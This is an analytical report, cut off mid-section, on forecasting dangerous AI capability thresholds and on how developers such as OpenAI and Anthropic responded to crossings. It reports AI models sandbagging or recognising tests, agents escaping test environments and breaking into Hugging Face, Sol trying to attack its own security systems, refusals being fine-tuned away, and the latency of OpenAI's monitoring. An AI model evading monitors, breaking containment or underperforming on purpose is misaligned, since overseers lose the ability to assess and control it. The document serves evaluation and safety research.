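Forecasters need a measure of ability that keeps working as models improve, and individual tests rarely do. The newsletter Understanding AI reports the scores of successive models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 got 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. Two years later, GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2%. Models were still improving, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can hardly score above 93%. Tests like this are informative only when scores are well above the guessing rate and well below the maximum.

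The research organization Epoch AI deals with this by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the index uses item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test, and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. With a set to 1, a model three units below the difficulty succeeds 5% of the time, and one three units above it 95%. Because harder tests have higher values of d, researchers can keep extending the scale upwards. Anthropic has its own version, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Its scores aren't directly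 comparable with Epoch's public ones, because few results link the two sets of tests.

Kaplan's December 2026 article presented these scores alongside pretraining loss. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported the values from Kaplan's charts, and a selection appears below. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that Anthropic's loss figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company measures loss on its own code, although the slopes can be compared.

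| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
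| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025 while their loss stayed the same. Loss would have been even more misleading to a forecaster comparing GPT-4.5 with o3, because GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. The pattern persists to some extent, since Anthropic's August 2026 internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

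OpenAI's safety ratings for GPT-4.5 show the same thing for dangerous abilities. When the model came out in February 2025, it was the largest OpenAI had trained, but OpenAI rated it Low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously, while its reasoning models had been rated Medium. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the model brought no new risks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* described pretraining and reasoning as separate "axes of intelligence", and GPT-4.5 had advanced only in pretraining. OpenAI also wrote at release that it was still exploring what the model could do.

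In November 2026, Pachocki argued that the methods used to build AI systems are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, RL and better tools draw on intelligence the model already has, and developers should expect the main surprises when pretraining improves.

Some recent evidence links lower pretraining loss to greater hacking ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level for cyberattack skills that same February. Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed Anthropic in April, had a loss of 0.250, well below the Sonnet models' 0.279.

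But pretraining can't explain why OpenAI's models improved so much in the years before that, when their loss hardly moved. Loss fell faster in 2026, but 机器之心 notes that METR saw no comparable acceleration in the Epoch index of capabilities. Developers also expanded RL during 2026, so a new skill that appeared alongside a lower loss may have come from both pretraining and RL. The most reasonable reading is that pretraining affects how much later training can achieve, but that a developer has to finish the later training to find out how much it did.

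The change of pace also affects forecasts of when a model will reach a given loss. OpenAI's best internal model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki expects "transformative" abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate of improvement, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the rate that held until early 2026, it would have needed about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and more than two years to reach 0.68. A careful forecaster at the end of 2025 would have had little reason to expect the faster rate.

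Even the faster trend predicts only when the loss will be reached, not which abilities will come with it. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that OpenAI tries to make testable predictions, but that its large training runs are experiments and "we are sometimes surprised by their results". Pachocki added that results become harder to interpret as models improve, and that current methods tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A developer's forecasts are therefore likely to be most accurate for the abilities it already tracks.

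### Recent jumps in cyberattack skills

Cyberattack skills have produced large surprises even though they are among the abilities developers track most closely. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common test, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that GPT-5 solved 27% of the company's challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November.

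The jump looked dramatic partly because of where the scores fell in the test's range. The odds of success (the chance of solving a challenge divided by the chance of failing) rose by a factor of about 8.6. The same improvement would have raised a model's score from 2% to only 15%, or from 90% to 99%, and either would have attracted much less attention. The gain was still large for three months. It also came before OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly, which Mowshowitz dates to GPT-5.3, two versions later. The jump therefore fits poorly with the view that surprises come mainly from pretraining.

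Nobody seems to have publicly predicted a rise of that size. OpenAI made a forecast only after seeing the rise, when it wrote in the documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected its models to cross the High threshold in the near future. GPT-5.3-Codex crossed it less than three months later. The forecast came early enough to be useful, although it gave no date.

Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills surprised Anthropic in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned the flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, which it attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

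That account makes sense, because much of what a model needs to repair a program also helps it break one. It also means that a developer can't avoid a crossing just by leaving hacking out of the training. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last long. Anthropic had predicted the direction of change correctly, but it had not said that the gap would close with its next major model.

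Tests that count completed steps can make new capabilities easier to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute's Folkerts and colleagues reported that, with a fixed amount of computing, models completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. The best single attempt completed 22. No model completed all 32, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown no progress over those 18 months.

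Then Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent, that would correspond to about 96% accuracy per step, and raising it to 99% would bring success on the whole attack to 72%. Anyone who had seen the step counts in March could reasonably have expected a model to finish before long, but couldn't have told from the counts which model would be first. After April, they could reasonably have expected the success rate to climb quickly.

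*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that in December both models compromised the institute's hardest network without help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only that summer, never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the Astra models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

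The conditions somewhat favored the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The change from no successes to complete success within a few months is too large to attribute to the error alone without evidence that Sol would have succeeded with the same access.

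OpenAI had given Astra that rating three months earlier, so the result should not have surprised the company by December. However, OpenAI based the rating on tests of an existing model. There appears to be no public forecast from before Astra's training that the next generation would reach this level. OpenAI's conduct in August suggests that it had no confident private forecast either, since a company expecting a Critical model that month would have had environments ready that met its own security standard.

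## Capabilities discovered after training

OpenAI discovered what Astra could do while it was still developing the model. A developer can also finish a model, test it, conclude that it is below every threshold, and learn months later that it is above one. This can happen without further training, because what a model can do in practice also depends on the prompts people write, the tools they connect, how much computing they pay for and how many attempts they allow. Fine-tuning does change the model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets), but it is cheap enough that many people besides the developer can do it.

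The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test brought out of a model and what better methods could bring out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is "just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the ability. The audit cites the evaluation company Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail when they get only a bare question, then succeed once testers add tools and supporting software.

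### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to raise a model's score as much as improvements made after training did. If a model with a new technique scores as well as a model trained with five times as much compute without it, the technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

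Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing Toolformer's training compute more than 20 times.

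| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking it to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 on three kinds of test | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| A web browser, for answering questions | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
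| Software that runs the model as an agent | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost around $50 million. A technique for improving the model would cost $50,000 at 0.1% of that amount, or $5,000 at 0.01%. A great many organizations could therefore have afforded to improve GPT-4, not just the very few that could have trained it.

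The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and inventors of a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. A gain on one test may be a poor guide to gains on others. Training models to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 when human judges rated how well the models did so, but it brought no improvement on many other language tests. The gains from several techniques used together probably don't multiply neatly.

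Developers have since built much of this list into training. They now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a 2026 test already includes gains that a 2023 test would have missed. But tests can still miss some gains, since the 2025 forecasts for software-repair agents in the previous section depended heavily on elicitation.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) studied this in two families of models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It estimated a model's "effective" dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous questions it answers by its score on harmless questions about related subjects. Suppose a small model scores 20% and a large one 60%, and both answer only a tenth of dangerous questions. Their effective capabilities are 2% and 6%. Removing all refusals raises these to 20% and 60%, an increase of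 18 points for the small model and 54 for the large one. In both families tested, the increase was greater for larger models. The measure may overstate the danger if models would score lower on dangerous subjects than on the harmless ones used in their place.

### More computing at the time of use

Even with the same prompts and tools, a model usually does better if it can work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) by letting models use far more tokens than testers usually allow. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier part of its work with a summary so that it could continue. Models could also submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI when the token limit was raised above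 the usual level.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
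| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied a lot between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a rise of 11.7 points is between one and two extra problems. The two software tests already had generous token limits, which may explain why raising them made little difference. Extra tokens also hardly helped on HealthBench, even though its original limit was not generous.

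For safety thresholds, this matters most in hacking. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores at that point are minimums. McFadyen and colleagues also kept their methods simple and used the same software for every model, so a determined attacker with custom tools might do better.

Newer models generally gained more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early as the budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. A developer that runs the same test with the same budget on each new model may therefore underestimate the newer ones by more.

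### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an ability works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The last column of the table gives the success rates that a tester can rule out with 95% confidence if every attempt fails.

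| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 0.1% ability | Chance of seeing a 1% ability | Chance of seeing a 10% ability | Rates ruled out if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% | above 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | above 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | above 0.3% |

A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail ten attempts in a row 11% of the time, so ten failures don't show that a model lacks a capability. Claude Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and at that rate it would have failed every attempt in most ten-attempt tests. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, so a tester who ran it once would probably have seen it fail.

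A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold therefore holds only for a stated amount of testing. Reporting "no successes in 100 attempts, each with up to 10 million tokens and these tools" lets others compare the testing with an attacker's resources. No such test can establish that the model is incapable of the task.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because some tasks are beyond a model however often it tries. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions that models answered correctly at least once rose from 42% with one attempt to 61% with ten. If models had a 42% chance of solving each question on every attempt, they would have solved more than 99% of the questions in ten attempts. Some of the shortfall arose because the attempts were shorter, but many of the questions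 were probably too hard for the models. On FrontierMath, the gain was under three percentage points, and the three newest models did better with one long attempt.

An attacker also has to recognize which attempt worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and only 9 when they didn't. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can try a thousand attacks on a copy and see whether each one succeeds, without anyone noticing. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need materials and laboratory time to check each set of instructions. A 1% success rate is therefore more alarming for software attacks, and testers should allow many more attempts when evaluating them.

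### Models that suspect a test

More attempts won't reveal an ability if the model performs differently whenever it detects signs of a test. Tests often have recognizable features, such as an invented company or an unusually tidy task. A model that detects them might put in less effort, refuse more often, behave more carefully or deliberately give a wrong answer. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

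In December 2026, AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. In 96% of the episodes of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

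The figure shows that testers can no longer assume that a model like this takes a test for real work. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test, acted differently as a result, or hid an ability. To show that it hid an ability, researchers would need to give it the same tasks with and without signs of a test and find that it did worse when the signs were present. This is harder because the model raised the question in 96% of episodes, which leaves few for comparison. Researchers would have to remove the signs and check that the model no longer suspected a test. They would also need to know how often it suspects one in ordinary use, since a suspicion that is always present can't explain a difference between the two settings.

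Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring an effect on behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the company's automated audits of how Mythos 5.2 behaves. Tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the records, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much these choices changed the results, or in which direction. A model might have behaved better because it suspected a test. The audit would then be too optimistic about its conduct, even if the model hid no skill.

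*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarizes AISI's December 2025 findings on sandbagging. Models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompted them to, but AISI had no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. Those findings predate Mythos 5.2 by almost a year. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed among the limitations that awareness of tests might be more common than it believed.

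Mismatched scores on related skills could be another clue. A model that was excellent at repairing software but oddly poor at attacking it would deserve a closer look, because the two skills overlap so much. If it already had the ability to attack software, fine-tuning it on examples of successful attacks should raise its score quickly.

### Retesting, wider margins and outside testers

A developer can retest its models on a schedule or after a set improvement. Anthropic's 2025 policy did both, calling for a full assessment when a model's gains on automated tests were equivalent to a fourfold increase in training compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated. Several of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied each produced more than a fourfold gain, at least on the tests that suited them, so a single new technique could be enough to require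 a full assessment.

Retesting on a schedule works even if nobody has noticed an improvement, but it can be slow. A model that Anthropic tested in June 2026 would have been due for a six-month retest in December, after the company had released two successors. A rule that requires retesting after an improvement can work faster, but only if someone tries the new technique on the old model. Developers have good reason to try this when a technique makes their latest model much better, because customers may still be using the older ones.

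If a model refuses to write an attack, the test records a failure, even though a thief who stole the model could fine-tune the refusals away. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore included tests on versions without refusals. These tests show what a model can do when it cooperates, but they don't rule out sandbagging, because a model could comply with every request and still deliberately do poor work.

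For techniques that don't exist yet, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer. McFadyen and colleagues provide a way to estimate part of its size, by measuring how fast the score is still rising when the test reaches its token limit:

rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 30% with 5 million tokens and 33% with 10 million. The rate is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. If the trend continues, the model will reach 40% at about 50 million tokens and 43% at 100 million, so a score of 33% should not reassure a developer whose alarm is set at 40%. The formula is only a starting point, because these curves eventually flatten and it doesn't account for a new tool or a better prompt.

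Company policies are often vague about how much elicitation effort to assume. METR found in March 2025 that only seven of twelve frameworks covered full elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to scale its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it worries about. The evaluation scored this promise 75%, partly because the company hadn't specified those resources or how much compute it would use for fine-tuning.

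Outside testers may try methods that the developer's staff did not think of, but they rarely have much time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had its main observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23 but did not publish them until November 9, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text (METR, 2026).

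Developers also decide who can test their models before release. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave models internet access during a hacking test because real attackers would have it, and in a few runs the models acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around October 1. Realistic tools make a test more informative, but testers need strong containment before using them.

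None of these remedies replaces the others. If a developer could make only one improvement, giving models more attempts and higher token limits on hacking tests would be a sensible choice, because the evidence that current tests stop too early is strongest for those tests.

### Internal, hosted and public models

A developer's options after a late discovery depend on who has the model. If only its own staff have it, the developer can stop every copy, cut off tools and internet access, and test again under better security. It then has to find out what the model did while everyone thought it was below the threshold.

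With a hosted model, customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights, so the developer can still tighten filters, limit access to vetted users or withdraw the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model offered under two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to the public and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted users and permits more of that work. Anthropic judged with "some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. If later elicitation showed otherwise, the company could change the safeguards on both services without retraining the model.

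A developer that discovers a capability after releasing a model can't take back the answers customers have already received. Old records can help it look for misuse, but only if it has kept them. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. It can remove the download from its own site, but other people will have copies and can run them without filters or monitoring. They can also add tools, allow thousands of attempts or fine-tune the refusals away. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* tested models with fairly simple safeguards. Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning might hold up better, although the paper cites later research that found them relatively brittle.

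The developer can still warn governments and the people most likely to face an attack, help software companies fix the flaws the model can find, and hold back its next model. Most of the useful precautions have to come before publication, such as testing a fine-tuned copy without refusals, making many more attempts than for a hosted model, and leaving a wider margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

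## What developers must do after a crossing, and what OpenAI did with Astra

If a developer discovers a crossing while only its own staff have the model, it can stop training, continue it under tighter containment, hold back the release, limit internal use, or lock away or delete the saved copies. These responses address different dangers, so a developer usually needs more than one.

### Possible responses

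Stopping the run keeps the model from gaining more ability. During pretraining, stopping has little other effect, because the model has no tools to act with yet. During RL, the model may run code or search for information as it practices, so stopping the run also stops any actions the model is taking.

Halting the run doesn't end the danger, because the developer still has the model. Training programs save copies of the weights at intervals so that a hardware fault won't destroy months of work. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who stole that file could use the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. An employee could misuse it too. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time, so halting training alone would not have prevented the break-in.

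A developer can encrypt the saved model, let fewer people open it and keep it off networks. Deleting it prevents theft but also destroys the best means of finding out what happened. Suppose a developer saved 32 copies during the last month of training and learns that the final one has a dangerous ability. If the ability never weakened during that month, the developer can test a copy from the middle, rule out the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Five tests would identify the earliest dangerous copy, and the developer could restart from the one before it with different training. Deleting the model also leaves the training data and code, which the developer could use to build it again.

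Continuing under tighter containment lets researchers keep testing the model and building safeguards for it. This is riskier if the model has become good at hacking, which may let it defeat the containment, than if it has become good at designing pathogens, which doesn't help it escape from an isolated computer.

Developers restrict internal use because of what staff, or the model working for them, might do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example that the company published in July. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring that follows a whole task.

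Holding back a release keeps customers from misusing the model, and the developer can reverse the decision at any time. It does not prevent someone from stealing the model, or the model from acting on its own inside the company.

### What the safety frameworks require

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards aren't in place. Companies differ in how firmly they commit to pausing in their own frameworks.

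OpenAI's 2025 framework has the plainest wording. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt can therefore end once OpenAI has specified these measures, but a separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while development continues, so OpenAI also has to apply them.

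The 2025 framework had no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but the new version wasn't ready when the question came up with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting the framework.

The promise to halt is also voluntary. OpenAI's separate document for complying with Californian and European law covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A Critical model still in training could fall outside the document.

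Anthropic previously had a similar commitment. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. GovAI describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

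Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes this passage and adds that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

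Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz also wrote that if Anthropic couldn't make such a commitment, other companies had little reason to try.

Anthropic's argument for dropping its broad promise to pause is strongest against a long pause over dangers that its rivals are creating anyway. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people attack computer networks, withholding a similar one protects the public less. The argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks to secure a model that might escape or be stolen. A break-in by Anthropic's own model would harm its victims regardless of what competitors were doing, and a short delay would reduce the company's influence only slightly. The argument might not have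 justified dropping a narrower promise, limited to containment and security.

Google DeepMind has left itself more discretion. Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, if a model reached an early-warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put further deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. METR counted this among the industry's conditions for halting in an early edition of its comparison, although the second option let the company comply without halting anything. In a February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

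Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are hard to meet because competitors rarely publish enough to confirm how well their safeguards work.

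An easier route in the same framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This provision does not require OpenAI to announce anything. A rival's careless release could thus make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate without any formal change to the rules. OpenAI did not invoke the provision in its three main statements on Astra, in August and September.

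Anthropic introduced an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" in version 3.0 of its policy, and the current version still includes it. After the 2026 rewrite, OpenAI's sentence about halting was the clearest promise of its kind left among the three companies, and OpenAI had to apply it within six months.

### Astra from August to its release

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements.

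The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) and could call in security staff to interrupt the model. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside testers.

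Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* was more skeptical. It pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that the company was now relying on containment to hold a model that was better at breaking out. It also doubted that the pause would last under commercial pressure.

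On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check the models' behavior and its safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI also described its new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions together. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the problem looked like a violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The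 activity could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if staff met both deadlines.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring the model took roughly 20% as much computing as running it (inference). The figure is smaller as a share of a whole training run. If running the model took 60% of a run's computing and updating its weights took the rest, monitoring would add 12% to the total. A company that uses this much computing for monitoring still has to give up some research or buy more processors.

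On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large RL run for future versions of Astra, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that it had determined Astra was Critical, and published some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Developers had disclosed these flaws only between June and August. On the new test, Astra managed to run code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

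Those two flaws are better evidence about the Critical threshold than the perfect score is, because a test built on known flaws can't show that a model finds new ones.

OpenAI also described expert-led assessments against harder targets, but did not say who the experts were. In a hardened browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control.

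This is strong evidence of the skill that the threshold describes. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence that it did not publish, and the UK institute's December results later supported the rating.

OpenAI decided at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In testing, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI therefore also relied on separate filters, stricter treatment of high-risk accounts, and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get those abilities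 first, followed by more defenders through an access program called Daybreak Blue.

To test Astra's own conduct, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to situations that look different, because OpenAI had designed the test after the July incident and had trained Astra to respect such limits.

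On September 1, the company said only that Astra would be available "soon". It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, under November 5.

### What followed from the threshold and what from Hugging Face

OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results in the same weeks, and press coverage often merged them. For most of the measures OpenAI took, its statements show which of the two it was responding to.

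| Measure | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Stopping research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, until staff had reviewed each workload | Hugging Face |
| Two-week pause in RL | Hugging Face |
| Wider monitoring of RL and tests for models as capable as Sol or more | Hugging Face |
| Holding the largest RL run until August 28 | Both |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | Astra's possible Critical rating |
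| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the strictest security level | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Delaying release to strengthen protection against misuse | Astra's possible Critical rating |

The reason for the two-week pause is the least clear. On August 18, OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On September 1, it wrote that it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, after the incident to harden its training systems. The later account is more specific. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also supports it, dating OpenAI's first halt to July. If that date is right, the pause began before OpenAI had concluded anything about Astra.

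OpenAI would probably have paused its RL runs even without the Astra finding, so the best-known pause of the summer is poor evidence that capability thresholds make companies stop training. The finding did affect security, monitoring and the release date.

### Whether a partial pause was a halt

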